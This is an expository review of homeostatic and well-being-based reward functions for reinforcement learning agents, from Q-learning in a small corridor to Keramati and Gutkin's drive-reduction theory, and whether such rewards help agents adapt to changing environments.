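# Homeostatic and well-being-based rewards for artificial agents, and whether they improve adaptation

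## Rewards that come from inside the agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each step. In most applications, a designer ties the reward to the task, for example by always giving one point for reaching the goal and zero otherwise. Some researchers compute it partly from the agent's own condition. A homeostatic reward depends on the agent's internal state, a set of simulated bodily variables such as stored energy, and is positive when an action brings those variables closer to their ideal values, called set points. A well-being reward depends on how the outcome compares with what the agent expected, or with a target called the aspiration level.

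Both ideas come from the study of animals, so the papers use words like hunger, happiness and pain. In the programs, these words name quantities in a learning rule, and the experiments provide no evidence about whether an agent feels anything.

The claim is that such rewards help an agent adapt, meaning that it recovers its performance after its environment changes during its lifetime. An environment is non-stationary if its rewards or rules change in this way. Ordinary agents do badly in non-stationary environments, and a very small world can show why.

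### A corridor with food at one end

In *The pursuit of happiness*, Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022) explain their larger simulations using a world of four cells in a row, numbered 1 to 4, with food in cell 4. The agent's state is the cell it occupies. In every state, it can choose left, right or stay. A step that ends in cell 4 earns a reward of 1, and any other step earns 0.

The agent tries to maximise its return, the sum of all future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less. With γ = 0.99, a reward one step later is multiplied by 0.99, and one a hundred steps later by about 0.37.

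Many of the agents in this literature use Q-learning, an algorithm that Watkins described in *Learning from Delayed Rewards* (1989). The agent keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for each pair of state and action. The entry is its current estimate of the return from taking action a in state s and choosing the best-looking actions from then on. After each step the agent corrects the entry it has just used:

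Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward the agent just received, s′ is the cell it is now in, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The term in square brackets is the reward prediction error, the difference between the new estimate of the step's value and the value stored in the table. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of that error added to the stored value.

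The table starts with zeros everywhere, and α = 0.1. While the agent wanders through cells 1 to 3, every error is zero and the table doesn't change. When it first steps right from cell 3 into the food, the error is 1, and the entry for "right in cell 3" rises to 0.1. If the agent now stays, the entry for "stay in cell 4" rises to 0.1, then to 0.1999, and keeps rising. The next time the agent goes right from cell 2, it still gets no reward, but the entry for "right in cell 2" rises because cell 3 now has a positive entry. Value spreads back from the food one cell at a time, until the highest-valued action in every other cell is the one that moves towards the food.

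The agent has to find its first reward by chance, and if it then always takes the action with the highest entry, it may settle for the first one that brings a reward. The usual remedy is ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the one with the highest entry. Another is optimistic initialisation, which starts all the entries too high. An action's entry then drops when the agent tries it, so the agent turns to actions it hasn't tried. This effect fades as the agent learns the true values.

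### Why the agent stays after the food has gone

The agent collects a reward of 1 for each step it stays in cell 4. Its estimate of the value of staying rises until it satisfies x = 1 + 0.99x, which gives x = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

If the food is then removed, the estimated value of staying falls slowly. The next step gives a reward of 0, so the update compares the old value of 100 with 0 + 0.99 × 100 = 99, finds an error of −1, and with α = 0.1 lowers the entry to 99.9. The change is small because only 1 of the 100 points came from the immediate reward, while the other 99 came from the agent's estimate of future rewards. Every further step at the empty site multiplies the entry by 0.999. If another option has a steady value of 50, the agent needs 693 steps before its table ranks that option higher, and if the value is 10, it needs 2,302. Raising α to 0.9 reduces these figures to 77 and 255,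 but a learning rate that high makes the estimates unstable wherever rewards are random.

The neighbouring cells are a bigger problem. A fully trained agent values "left" in cell 4 at 99, because from cell 3 it can walk straight back to where the food used to be. It therefore steps left fairly soon, but "right" in cell 3 is still valued at 100, so it returns. All of these values have to fall before the agent stops going back. Random exploration helps little in the meantime. If the food has moved to cell 1 and ε is 0.1, the agent picks "left" at random about one time in thirty, and it needs three such picks in a row, a chance of about one in 27,000.

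Dubey and colleagues ran a short version of this. They moved the food from cell 4 to cell 1 at step 50, and the agent that learned from food alone had not found it when the run ended at step 100. Fifty steps are too few for the estimate to have passed 40 at any learning rate, so an agent trained for longer would have been even slower to find the food.

One could address the problem by changing how the agent learns. A model-based agent, which learns how its world works and plans with that knowledge, can revise its whole policy after a local change, whereas Q-learning has to relearn its values from direct experience. The work described below mostly changes the reward instead. If food gave less reward to an agent that was already full, or if an empty site gave a negative reward, the same Q-learning table would reverse its ranking much sooner.

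### From homeostasis to drive

Living bodies keep their temperature, water and blood sugar within narrow limits, which physiologists call homeostasis. In 1948 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby completed the homeostat, a machine meant to show that a mechanism with no built-in purpose could have this kind of stability. It had four connected electrical units, each with a needle that could swing away from the centre of its range. When a needle swung too far, a switch kept changing that unit's settings at random until the whole machine settled. Ashby thought of adaptation as behaviour that keeps a few essential variables within their limits. The homeostat had no reward and kept no record of which settings had worked.

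The American psychologist Clark Hull had already proposed a link between bodily balance and learning in 1943. In Hull's theory, a bodily deficit creates a drive, such as hunger or thirst, which energises behaviour. Behaviour that reduces the drive becomes more likely in future. A neutral signal that regularly comes before the reduction becomes reinforcing itself, much as value spreads back along the corridor.

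The theory was influential, but some evidence contradicted it. Singh, Lewis and colleagues describe some of this evidence in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. Under certain conditions, hungry rats would rather explore than eat, and will cross electrified grids to reach new places. Monkeys will press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. A learned association between exploring and food is an unlikely explanation, because children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned much of the kind, and exploration keeps its appeal without the repeated pairing that a learned reward needs. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021) raise another difficulty in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, which is that animals eat and drink ahead of need, when there is no deficit for a drive to measure.

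This second objection looks less serious once the agent can learn to predict. Ashby and Roger Conant later argued that a good regulator of any system must be a model of that system. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, take the principle to mean that an animal has to learn about its surroundings in order to regulate its body. They define drive as the distance of the internal state from its set points, and reward as the fall in drive from one step to the next. An agent that maximises such rewards over time has a reason to act before a deficit occurs. The definition still gives no reward for looking out of a window, so the objection from curiosity stands.

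Standard reinforcement learning theory leaves the choice of reward to the designer, as Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) point out in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*. Drive reduction provides a rule for computing the reward. The result is a number that can replace r in the Q-learning update, so in principle a homeostatic agent and a conventional one can differ only in the code that computes the reward.

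### Searching for a reward

The other line of work starts from the designer's side. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separate two jobs that a reward normally does at once. It defines success, and it also steers the learning. They call the measure of success fitness. Dubey and colleagues call it the objective reward, and the signal from which the agent learns the subjective reward. The two may differ, and the optimal reward framework turns the choice of the second into a search problem:

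r* = argmax over r of E[ F(h) ]

Here r is a candidate subjective reward, h is the complete history of an agent that spends its lifetime learning from r, and F(h) is the objective score of that lifetime. E averages over environments drawn from some distribution and over chance events within them. The designer, or evolution, searches across many lives for a good reward, and within each of those lives the agent searches for good behaviour.

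Their first experiment happens to combine the two lineages. An agent lives for 75,000 steps in a grid of 36 cells with food in one corner and water in another. Eating removes its hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds one to the score. Drinking adds nothing, but a thirsty agent cannot eat, and after a drink thirst returns with probability 0.1 per step. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a value to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, and −0.01 for being hungry only. Every reward function that beat the best purely food-based one penalised thirst, although the score does not count thirst. Performance depended a good deal on the size of this penalty, peaking at a difference of 0.04 between the two hungry states. Agents with too strong an aversion to thirst drank so much that they ate too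 little.

So the search produced something like a drive for water, although it wasn't based on a theory of drives. The resemblance is imperfect, because the winning function gave 1.0 to an agent that was fed but thirsty and 0.5 to one that was fed and not thirsty, and a drive measure would rank these the other way round. This reversal probably means little, because the agent was so rarely fed.

An agent can earn more of the objective reward by learning from a different, subjective reward. Singh and colleagues attribute this gain to the agent's limitations: it does not live long enough to finish learning, or it cannot observe what it needs to know. An agent with unlimited time, a fixed environment and a sufficient view of it could not earn more this way. Because a well-chosen subjective reward compensates for such limitations, there is reason to expect it to help after a change, when what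 the agent has learned is out of date.

The candidate rewards include the objective reward itself, so the best candidate can never do worse on average than the objective reward. The winner of a search should therefore do at least as well as the conventional agent, and the interesting results are how much better it does and why.

### What a fair test needs

An experimenter needs a score that is independent of a new reward to show that the reward improves adaptation. Total subjective reward is unsuitable because doubling every reward doubles the total, yet a Q-learning agent that started from a table of zeros at a fixed learning rate would still take the same steps. Closeness to the set points is also a poor measure if only one of the agents trained on it. Food collected, survival time and accuracy are better, although survival time is close to the homeostatic reward when the agent dies from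 running out of energy.

A test of adaptation also needs an environment that changes during the agent's life, because faster learning in a fixed world is a different achievement. In an early example from Singh and colleagues, two boxes stay empty for the first 10,000 steps of a life and hold food for the remaining 10,000. The reward function that scored best in their search gave −0.01 for being hungry with a half-open box and −0.05 for other hungry states. Its agent therefore learned to open boxes before they held food, and it ate at a nearly constant rate from the moment food appeared. The agent with the best food-based reward only began learning to open them at that point. The first agent did better after the change, but the search had scored candidate rewards on lives with the same switch at the same step. The winning reward was therefore selected for this particular change and might give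 no advantage after a different one.

The baseline deserves as much tuning as the new agent, and Dubey and colleagues partly did this. They tuned α and ε for every agent, and in the changing world they also allowed a learning rate that grows with the prediction error, which their conventional agent used. The tuning of the rewards was less even. They tried twenty levels for the agent that compares its reward with an aspiration level. They tried ten weights for the conventional reward, but these amount to a single candidate, because multiplying a reward by a constant doesn't change behaviour at any fixed learning rate. They also selected and compared the agents on the same 100 worlds, so a winner's average contains some luck, which matters mainly when two versions finish close together.

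The hardest requirement is a control that isolates the effect of the reward from other changes to the agent. A homeostatic agent usually observes its own internal state, an ability called interoception, so a conventional agent without that observation lacks information as well as the reward. If the new agent has a separate learner for each need, any improvement may come from the architecture. Exploration is easy to overlook. When rewards are negative, a value table that starts near zero is optimistic, which encourages the agent to try new actions. In the hungry-thirsty world, a reward of zero for everything except being fed did very badly, and Singh and colleagues suspect this was because it lacked that effect. They also tested a food-based reward that could take negative values, and the comparison with this stronger baseline is the better test of whether including thirst in the reward helps.

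A reward can also give an agent a form of memory. In another experiment by Singh and colleagues, a worm lies at the end of one of three corridors and reappears at the end of a different one each time the agent eats it. The agent cannot see the worm from a distance. An agent that planned its actions from the food reward alone ate on average 1.1 worms in 10,000 steps, because its learned model kept predicting food in the wrong place. With an added reward for actions it had not taken recently, it ate 409. An agent that moved at random ate 61, so most of the roughly four-hundredfold improvement reflects how completely the food-only planner got stuck. The agent with the added reward still ate almost seven times as much as the random one, but that reward depends on how long ago the agent last took each action in each place, a record the food-only planner did not have. Testing a food-only planner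 with access to the same record would have separated the effect of the reward from the effect of the memory.

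## Reward as the reduction of a bodily need

Keramati and Gutkin describe an agent's body as a point in a space with one axis for each regulated variable, such as energy, water or temperature. They call it the homeostatic space. The internal state is a point H = (h₁, …, h_N) in this space, and the set points together form another, H* = (h₁*, …, h_N*). In 2011, Keramati and Gutkin, in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation*, defined drive as a distance between the two:

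D(H) = ( |h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + … + |h_N* − h_N|ⁿ )^(1/m)

The exponents m and n control how strongly large deviations outweigh small ones, and how one need affects another. When both equal 2, drive is the Euclidean (straight-line) distance. The 2014 paper mistakenly names m = n = 1 as the Euclidean case, but those exponents just add the deviations.

An outcome K, such as a meal, moves the internal state from H to H + K. The homeostatic reward is the resulting fall in drive:

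r(H, K) = D(H) − D(H + K)

Suppose an agent is 4 units short of energy and 3 units short of water, and both exponents are 2. Its drive is √(16 + 9) = 5. A meal worth 2 units of energy leaves deficits of 2 and 3 and lowers the drive to √13, or about 3.61, so the reward is 1.39. A second such meal removes the remaining energy deficit and lowers the drive to 3, for a reward of 0.61. A third takes the agent 2 units past its energy set point and raises the drive back to 3.61, so the reward is −0.61. The designer chooses the set points and the exponents but never assigns a value to food.

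The formula doesn't specify where food is, so the agent has to learn that by trial and error. If the four-cell corridor has food in cell 4 and water in cell 1, an agent short of energy should go right and one short of water should go left. The value table therefore needs an entry for each combination of cell, internal state and action, and the agent needs interoception to know which entry applies. Once full, the agent has no reason to keep eating in cell 4, whereas an agent with a fixed reward for food would stay there forever.

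### Why more reward means less deviation

The main result of the theory is that an agent maximising this reward also keeps its body as close as possible to the set point over time. The proof takes a few lines. Call the drive at successive steps D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on. The discounted sum of rewards is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Every drive after D₀ appears twice, once as a cost and once, discounted by one more step, as a gain. Collecting the terms gives

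sum of discounted rewards = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The equation holds if the agent ends at its set point, the case Keramati and Gutkin treat, or if it runs forever with a bounded drive. Because D₀ is fixed before the agent makes its first choice and 1 − γ is positive, the policy that earns the most reward is the one with the smallest discounted sum of later drives.

With γ = 0.9, an agent with a drive of 5 earns 5 if it eats at once, because its drive falls to 0. If it waits two steps and then eats, it earns 0.81 × 5 = 4.05. If it lets its drive rise to 50, stays there for a step and then recovers completely, it loses 45 straight away and gains 50 two steps later, for a discounted total of −4.5. The agent therefore does best by eating at once and worst by letting its drive rise, as one would want.

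With γ = 1, all three agents receive a total reward of exactly 5. Because the factor 1 − γ is zero, the drives in between cancel and only the starting and final drives count. An agent that nearly starves and then eats gets the same total reward as one that eats immediately. Keramati and Gutkin offer this as a reason why animals discount future rewards. But the argument depends on rewarding changes in drive. An agent penalized at every step of a finite life by an amount equal to its drive would avoid long deviations even without discounting.

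The equation also means that total reward depends on where an agent starts, not only on how well it looks after itself. An agent that starts at its set point has D₀ = 0, so its total reward can never exceed zero, while a starving agent that finds food can receive much more.

### The same behaviour from a plain penalty

It may seem tidier to discount the later drive as well, and to pay D(t) − γD(t+1). The discounted sum then collapses to D₀ for every policy, so the agent has no reason to prefer eating to starving. Yoshida and colleagues connect homeostatic reward to reward shaping, a technique that Andrew Ng and colleagues analysed in 1999. They showed that a designer can add terms of this kind to any reward without changing which policy is best. The homeostatic reward contains such a term:

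D(t) − D(t+1) = [ D(t) − γD(t+1) ] − (1 − γ)D(t+1)

The part in square brackets cannot affect the optimal policy. The agent's preference for a healthy body comes entirely from the remaining part, a penalty proportional to its drive after each step.

For a Q-learning agent whose table includes the internal state, the two rewards are even closer than that. Define a new table Q′ by subtracting each state's drive from all of its entries, so that Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − D(s). Substituting this into the update turns the prediction error of the homeostatic agent into

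−(1 − γ)D(s′) + γ max Q′(s′, a′) − Q′(s, a)

This is the error of an agent that receives only the penalty. Subtracting the same number from the value of every action in a state doesn't change which action has the highest value, so the two agents also make the same choices. They differ only in their starting values. A homeostatic agent with a table of zeros behaves exactly like a penalised agent whose entries start at −D(s), the value of keeping the present drive forever. A penalised agent that starts from zeros begins as though all deviation were about to vanish, which is a form of optimistic initialisation. If one agent learns faster in an experiment, the difference comes from the starting values and the exploration they produce.

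### Acting before the need arises

Keramati and Gutkin's 2011 paper shows how their theory handles anticipation, which was a problem for Hull's, with the example of an animal that shivers when a cue warns it of cold. Shivering raises its temperature by k degrees above normal. The cold then lowers it by l degrees, and one step later it returns to normal. The discounted reward for the whole episode is

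V(k) = −(1 − γ)[ D(k) + γD(l − k) ]

where D(k) is the drive at a deviation of k degrees. Suppose drive is the square of the deviation, the cold will take away 2 degrees, and γ is 0.99. With no shivering, the term in square brackets is 0.99 × 4 = 3.96. If the animal first warms itself by 1 degree, the term is 1 + 0.99 = 1.99, so it does better to accept a small deviation now in exchange for a smaller one later. When γ is just below 1, the best response is to shiver by about half of the coming drop, and with γ = 1 every amount of shivering earns zero.

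This also depends on the exponents. For a single variable, drive is the deviation raised to the power n/m. If m and n are equal, each degree of early warming adds as much deviation as it later removes, and adds it sooner, so waiting is best. Anticipation is better than waiting in this example only if drive grows faster than the deviation, which requires n to be larger than m.

The 2014 paper applies the theory to data from an experiment that Mansfield and Cunningham published in 1980. Each day, rats received a distinctive cue followed by an injection of alcohol, which lowers their body temperature. Over eight days, the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day, the rats received the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to produce heat in response to the cue.

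Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent that sees the cue and chooses between a heat-producing response and doing nothing. It receives ethanol an hour later in either case. The value of each choice is the discounted sum of drive reductions over the next 24 hours. On average across 500 simulated agents, the agents chose the heat-producing response more often as training went on, and the temperature drop shrank. The response was built in, and the agents learned when to use it.

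The ninth day is a small test of what happens after a change. Without ethanol, the learned response raises the temperature past the set point and immediately produces a negative reward. In the rats, the response had weakened after four sessions without ethanol. An agent that returns to an empty food site gets no comparable negative reward, because finding nothing does not change the state of its body.

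### How needs change the value of an outcome

Keramati and Gutkin derive several predictions from the shape of the drive function. One is that, below the set point, a bigger meal is more rewarding. In experiments where each reward takes more lever presses than the last, rats keep pressing for longer when the food portions are larger, which fits this prediction. They also keep pressing for longer when they are hungrier, which the theory reproduces. In the worked example, the same meal gave a reward of 1.39 at an energy deficit of 4 and 0.61 at a deficit of 2.

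That second effect depends on the exponents. If energy is the agent's only need and both exponents are 2, drive equals the energy deficit, and a meal that restores 2 units of energy earns a reward of 2 whether the agent is starving or only slightly hungry. The 2014 paper therefore requires n > m > 1, which makes food more rewarding to a hungrier agent even when energy is its only need. The 2011 paper prints the condition with m larger than n, which would make food less rewarding to a hungrier agent with a single need.

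The theory also predicts that an unrelated need makes an outcome less rewarding. With exponents of 2 and an energy deficit of 4, the meal gives a reward of 2 if the agent isn't thirsty, 1.39 if it is 3 units short of water, and only 0.57 if it is 10 units short. (The formula for this in the 2014 paper has the wrong sign, but the text and the 2011 formula are right.) Similarly, in animals, hunger suppresses sexual behaviour and a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus. An artificial agent with this reward doesn't need a separate rule for choosing between needs, because the most urgent deficit dominates the reward.

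Some earlier models multiplied a fixed reward by the level of deprivation, so twice as much food was always worth twice as much. Under drive reduction, the reward peaks when a meal exactly meets the need. For the agent that is 4 units short of energy and 3 short of water, a meal of 4 units earns 2, a meal of 8 earns nothing because it leaves the agent with 4 units too many instead of 4 too few, and anything larger earns a negative reward. The curvature of the reward function also makes the agent avoid risk. In one simulation, two compartments supplied the same average amount of energy, one steadily and the other unpredictably, and the agent learned to prefer the steady one.

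Food takes time to digest, so the real fall in drive comes long after the agent has eaten. Keramati and Gutkin therefore assume that animals compute the reward from an estimate of that fall, based on taste and smell. This would explain why food injected into a vein usually fails to reward an animal, and why saccharin, which has no calories, does. The equivalence between reward and stability then holds only if the estimate is right on average.

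*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues, 2023) tested this version against data from rats. Rats that have lost sodium drink salt solutions they would normally avoid, and they drink lithium chloride as readily as sodium chloride because the two taste alike. Duriez and colleagues tuned their simulated rats so that potassium chloride made up about a tenth of what they drank when sodium chloride was also available. The simulated rats then treated lithium and sodium alike, but this is weak evidence because the model gives both salts the same initial estimate. Better evidence is that the simulated rats' prediction errors grew with sodium deprivation and shrank with satiety, as dopamine signals do in real rats.

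Keramati and Gutkin model overeating by adding a constant T, unrelated to need, to the reward for very tasty food. If drive is the squared deviation from the set point and each portion supplies K units, the bonus is equivalent to raising the set point by T/(2K). With portions of 2 units and a bonus of 4, the agent behaves as if its ideal energy level were 1 unit higher. The same would happen to an artificial agent if its designer combined homeostatic reward with a flat bonus for finding food.

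### Bodies that run down on their own

In the basic theory, the body changes only when the agent acts. An agent could reach its set point once and then do nothing for the rest of its life. Laurencon and colleagues raised this problem in 2021, and also pointed out that the discount factor counts actions, however much time passes between them. They moved the theory to continuous time, with a body that drifts away from its set point when the agent is idle. The reward at each moment is the rate at which drive is falling. Integration by parts gives the continuous version of the theorem:

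V = D(now) + ln(γ) × J

Here V is the discounted total reward and J is the discounted total drive from now on. Because ln(γ) is negative, the policy with the smallest J again has the largest V. For γ = 0.99, ln(γ) is −0.01005, close to the −0.01 in the step-by-step version.

Their agent trains one neural network to predict how its body and position will change, and another to estimate J. It uses these instead of Q-learning, which becomes unreliable when time steps are very short. At each step it usually picks the action with the lowest predicted drive and the most favourable predicted change in J, but sometimes it picks a random one. It is given the drive function but has to learn how its body works. In the 2021 simulation, it could walk, run, turn, eat and sleep in a closed two-dimensional world, and it tired both from movement and from lack of sleep. After training, its estimates of J were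 lowest near whichever resource it needed.

Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, ran a simpler version with two resources and set points of 1 and 2. The agent's internal levels fell to zero and below while it explored, but this did not kill it in the simulation. By 6,000 iterations the agent was beginning to hold the first resource near its set point, and by 8,000 it was approaching the set point for the second. Both levels stayed close to their set points in runs of up to 14,000 iterations.

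These simulations show that an agent can learn to regulate a body that keeps running down. But in both papers the resources stay in the same places, so the agent has nothing to relearn. Neither paper compares the homeostatic agent with one that has the same two networks but receives an ordinary food reward, which would show how much of the success comes from the homeostatic reward.

In their 2025 review, Yoshida and colleagues discuss bodies whose variables affect one another. A fever, for example, moves an infected animal's temperature away from the set point but helps to clear the infection. A homeostatic agent could learn to accept a larger deviation for a while in the same way, because it minimises deviation over a long period. Yoshida and colleagues also suggest giving the agent a model of its own body and letting it learn about the outside world. This division seems sensible, since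 a designer usually knows how fast a battery drains but not where the charging points will be.

The review is more cautious about exploration. An agent that has found water still has to look for food without getting too thirsty. Yoshida and colleagues suggest adding rewards for novelty or surprise, which they regard as compatible with homeostatic reward. If an agent with both kinds of reward adapts well, the exploration reward may be the reason.

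### Objections to set points

Some biologists doubt that bodies have set points. On the "settling point" view, a stable weight or temperature is where opposing influences balance, much as a lake's level depends on inflow and outflow. Keramati and Gutkin reply that such a system can be described by an energy function with its minimum at the balance point, and that this function plays the same role as drive. This answer is mathematically reasonable, but it leaves open what the animal's brain represents. A simulated agent clearly has set points, because its designer wrote them into the program.

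One can also express set points as probabilities. Keramati and Gutkin propose that a species' typical internal states follow a distribution proportional to e^(−D), where D is drive, so healthy states are common and high-drive states are rare. Drive is then, up to a constant, the negative logarithm of a state's probability, which is called surprise. This connects their theory to the free energy principle, according to which organisms act to avoid surprising observations.

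In *Homeostasis Revisited and Reformulated Through Hidden Markov Model Control*, Moreno-Bote (2026) accepts the goal of reaching desired observations, but argues for pursuing it by maximising the probability of those observations under the agent's policy. Calculating this probability is often difficult because it means summing over all the hidden states of the world that could produce the observations. Researchers therefore tend to maximise a variational lower bound, which is easier to calculate and never exceeds the logarithm of the true probability. Moreno-Bote finds that maximising the probability itself gives a better solution to the original homeostatic problem.

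A lower bound can rank policies wrongly because its distance from the true value may differ between them. Suppose one policy produces the desired observation with probability 0.6. Another produces it with probability 0.9 in half of all cases and 0.35 in the other half, which averages 0.625. The second is better if the aim is to maximise the probability of the observation. One simple lower bound takes the average of the logarithms instead of the logarithm of the average. It gives −0.51 for the first policy and −0.58 for the second, so an agent maximising it would wrongly pick the first.

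The argument isn't an objection to set points themselves, since Moreno-Bote's agent still has observations it is meant to reach. It also doesn't apply directly to Keramati and Gutkin's agents, which compute drive from the internal state and don't need the bound.

*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno Bote, 2026) studies agents with no preferred outcomes. These agents try to keep as wide a range of future states and actions open as possible. They still seek food, presumably because an agent without energy can do very little. In small worlds with uncertain food sources, they alternated between eating and exploring other sources, depending on their energy and beliefs. Agents using active inference, a method from the free energy tradition that specifies preferred outcomes in advance, mostly stayed around a single source. Knowing several sources should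 be useful if one fails, so an agent may not need a built-in target to behave in ways that help after a change.

### Optimal behaviour and relearning

The equivalence theorem compares complete policies. It identifies the best policy for a given world, but doesn't show how long an agent takes to find it, or to find a new one after the world changes.

Rewarding an agent for reducing its drive doesn't guarantee that it survives. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and drive equal to the deviation from the setpoint, one step at a deviation of 10 adds 10 to the discounted total, while twelve steps at a deviation of 1 add about 11.4. The optimal agent chooses the single large deviation, even if it would kill a real animal. A designer can prevent this by choosing exponents in the drive function that penalise extremes more heavily, or by including death in the simulation.

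Agents' behavior while learning can also differ from optimal behavior. Keramati and Gutkin simulated 100,000 agents that started 30 units from their set point and could raise or lower their internal state by one unit in each of 1,500 trials. None strayed more than 61 units from it. A learner choosing at random seldom takes many steps in one direction, and each harmful step makes the next one less likely. In further simulations, the agents still avoided extreme deviations with γ = 1, where the theorem gives no reason to prefer one route through the homeostatic space over another. The agents stayed safe because they learned in small steps, which would not protect an agent in a world where a single mistake is fatal.

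Homeostatic reward may slow learning, because the table needs separate entries for each combination of the agent's internal levels. The corridor's four cells and three actions make 12 entries. Ten levels of energy raise that to 120, and adding ten levels of water raises it to 1,200. In their 2011 paper, Keramati and Gutkin concede that a large combined table makes learning "rather impossible in practice". They suggest exploiting the fact that hunger affects how rewarding an outcome is but not where a step to the right takes the agent.

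An agent could instead leave its internal state out of the table and adjust the values when its needs change. Keramati and Gutkin consider multiplying every entry by the ratio of the new drive to the old one. This is exact only if all deficits have grown or shrunk in the same proportion. It also leaves the order of the entries unchanged, so an agent that has become thirsty rather than hungry would still pursue food, and more vigorously. An agent with a model of which action leads to which outcome can recalculate the rewards from the drive function and switch to water at once. This lets it adapt to a change in its body, but if someone moves the water, its model will be wrong too.

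The problem of the empty food site also remains. Suppose the corridor agent has a single need, its drive equals its energy deficit, and each step that ends in cell 4 removes one unit of that deficit. A fully trained agent that is 4 units short values staying in cell 4 at 1 + 0.99 + 0.98 + 0.97 = 3.94. Once the food has gone, staying there earns nothing and leaves the agent just as hungry, so the new estimate is 0.99 × 3.94 = 3.90. With a learning rate of 0.1, the table entry for staying drops by 0.004, or 0.1 per cent, the same proportion as for an agent with a fixed food reward. The entries for deficits of 3, 2 and 1 don't change. If the agent also burns energy, it gets a small punishment at each step, but it becomes hungrier, and the outdated values for staying in cell 4 are even higher in hungrier states.

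Homeostatic reward is more likely to help an agent adapt when the agent is full. A full agent gains nothing more by staying at the food, and if its reserves fall slowly, it loses little by going elsewhere. If it uses this time to explore, it may already know of another source when the first one disappears. Whether it finds one depends on how it explores, which the drive function does not determine.

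## A simulated robot whose reward depends on hunger and scarcity

A drive function with fixed weights gives a missing unit of food the same importance whether food is plentiful or rare. An agent would do better to start looking for food sooner where it is rare. *An Adaptive Robot Motivational System* (Konidaris and Barto, 2006) describes a robot that can learn to do this during its lifetime. The robot adjusts the priority of each of its several drives according to how hard the matching resource is to obtain.

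Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017), in *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, a survey of the field, write the total drive of such a robot as a weighted sum of its deviations:

D = θ₁|h₁* − h₁| + … + θ_N|h_N* − h_N|

Each weight θ depends on the current level of its variable and on the learned priority. Suppose the robot is 3 units short of energy and 4 units short of water. If both weights are 1, water is more urgent. If food has been hard to find and the weight on energy has risen to 2, the energy deficit counts as 6 and food becomes more urgent.

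Coninx, Guillot and Girard (2008) tested a related system in a simple survival task in *Adaptive motivation in a biomimetic action selection mechanism*. Their robot took the density of resources into account and was less wasteful when it could be without risking its survival. Its earlier adaptation strongly affected how it chose between two unequally abundant resources. This could also be a drawback, because a robot that had learned to prioritize water might keep doing so for a while after food became scarcer than water.

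In both systems, scarcity changes the strength of a drive. *Hedonic Value* (Cos, Cañamero and colleagues, 2013) includes scarcity directly in the reward formula. It defines hedonic value as a subjective reward that varies with the agent's internal state and surroundings.

### Three needs and three behaviours

The simulated robot has three internal variables: nutrition and stamina, which fall over time, and restlessness, which rises. Cos and colleagues call each variable's deviation from its set point a drive, and name the three drives hunger, fatigue and curiosity. The drives form a vector d, whose length, |d|, corresponds to what Keramati and Gutkin call drive.

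The robot wanders until it comes near an object, then chooses to eat, rest or interact. The behaviours an object permits are its affordances. For example, eating works only near something edible, and resting only near a shelter. If the robot chooses a behaviour the object doesn't permit, none of its drives decreases.

The robot learns with an actor-critic, an algorithm with two parts. The critic estimates the return from the current state, and the actor stores a preference for each behaviour. After a behaviour takes the robot from state s to state s′, the critic computes a prediction error:

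δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here V is the critic's estimate and γ is 0.9. A positive error raises both V(s) and the preference for the behaviour the robot has just chosen. The robot uses small neural networks instead of a table. Their inputs are the three drives and the three affordances of the nearby object, so the robot senses both its internal state (interoception) and what the object offers. It explores with an ε-greedy policy, choosing at random 20% of the time.

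The robot trains over many cycles, each starting with random deficits and ending when all three drives are close to zero. A simulated hormone, released when an internal variable suddenly changes, triggers each learning step. Cos and colleagues write that a failed behaviour earns a negative reward, but it releases no hormone, so it is unclear what triggers learning after a failure.

### The reward formula

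The reward for a behaviour that moves the robot from d_before to d_after is

r = [ 1 / (1 + λ) ] × [ (d_before − d_after) · u ] / |d_after|

The number λ describes how often the robot meets objects. The unit vector u points from the balance point, where all drives are zero, towards the robot's new state. The dot product measures how far the robot has moved towards balance along that line. This distance is close to the fall in |d|, and equal to it if the robot moves straight towards the balance point.

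Like plain drive reduction, this part of the formula gives the largest reward for reducing the most urgent need. Suppose hunger is 0.8, fatigue is 0.2 and curiosity is zero, and each successful behaviour lowers its drive by 0.1. Leaving λ aside, the reward is 0.132 for eating and 0.015 for resting.

Cos and colleagues divide the change in total drive by |d_after|, which makes a large difference to the reward. Moerland and colleagues leave out this division when they describe hedonic value as the change in total drive. If hunger is the robot's only need, a meal that lowers it from 0.9 to 0.8 earns 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. The same meal earns 0.1/0.1 = 1 when it lowers hunger from 0.2 to 0.1. Over the eight meals from 0.9 to 0.1, the robot earns 2.72, more than a third of it from the last meal. Cos and colleagues meant the reward to grow near the balance point, but for a single need this makes each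 successive meal more rewarding. That conflicts with the observation they use to motivate their work, that eating becomes less pleasant as an animal fills up. It also conflicts with Keramati and Gutkin's condition that food should be more rewarding to a hungrier agent.

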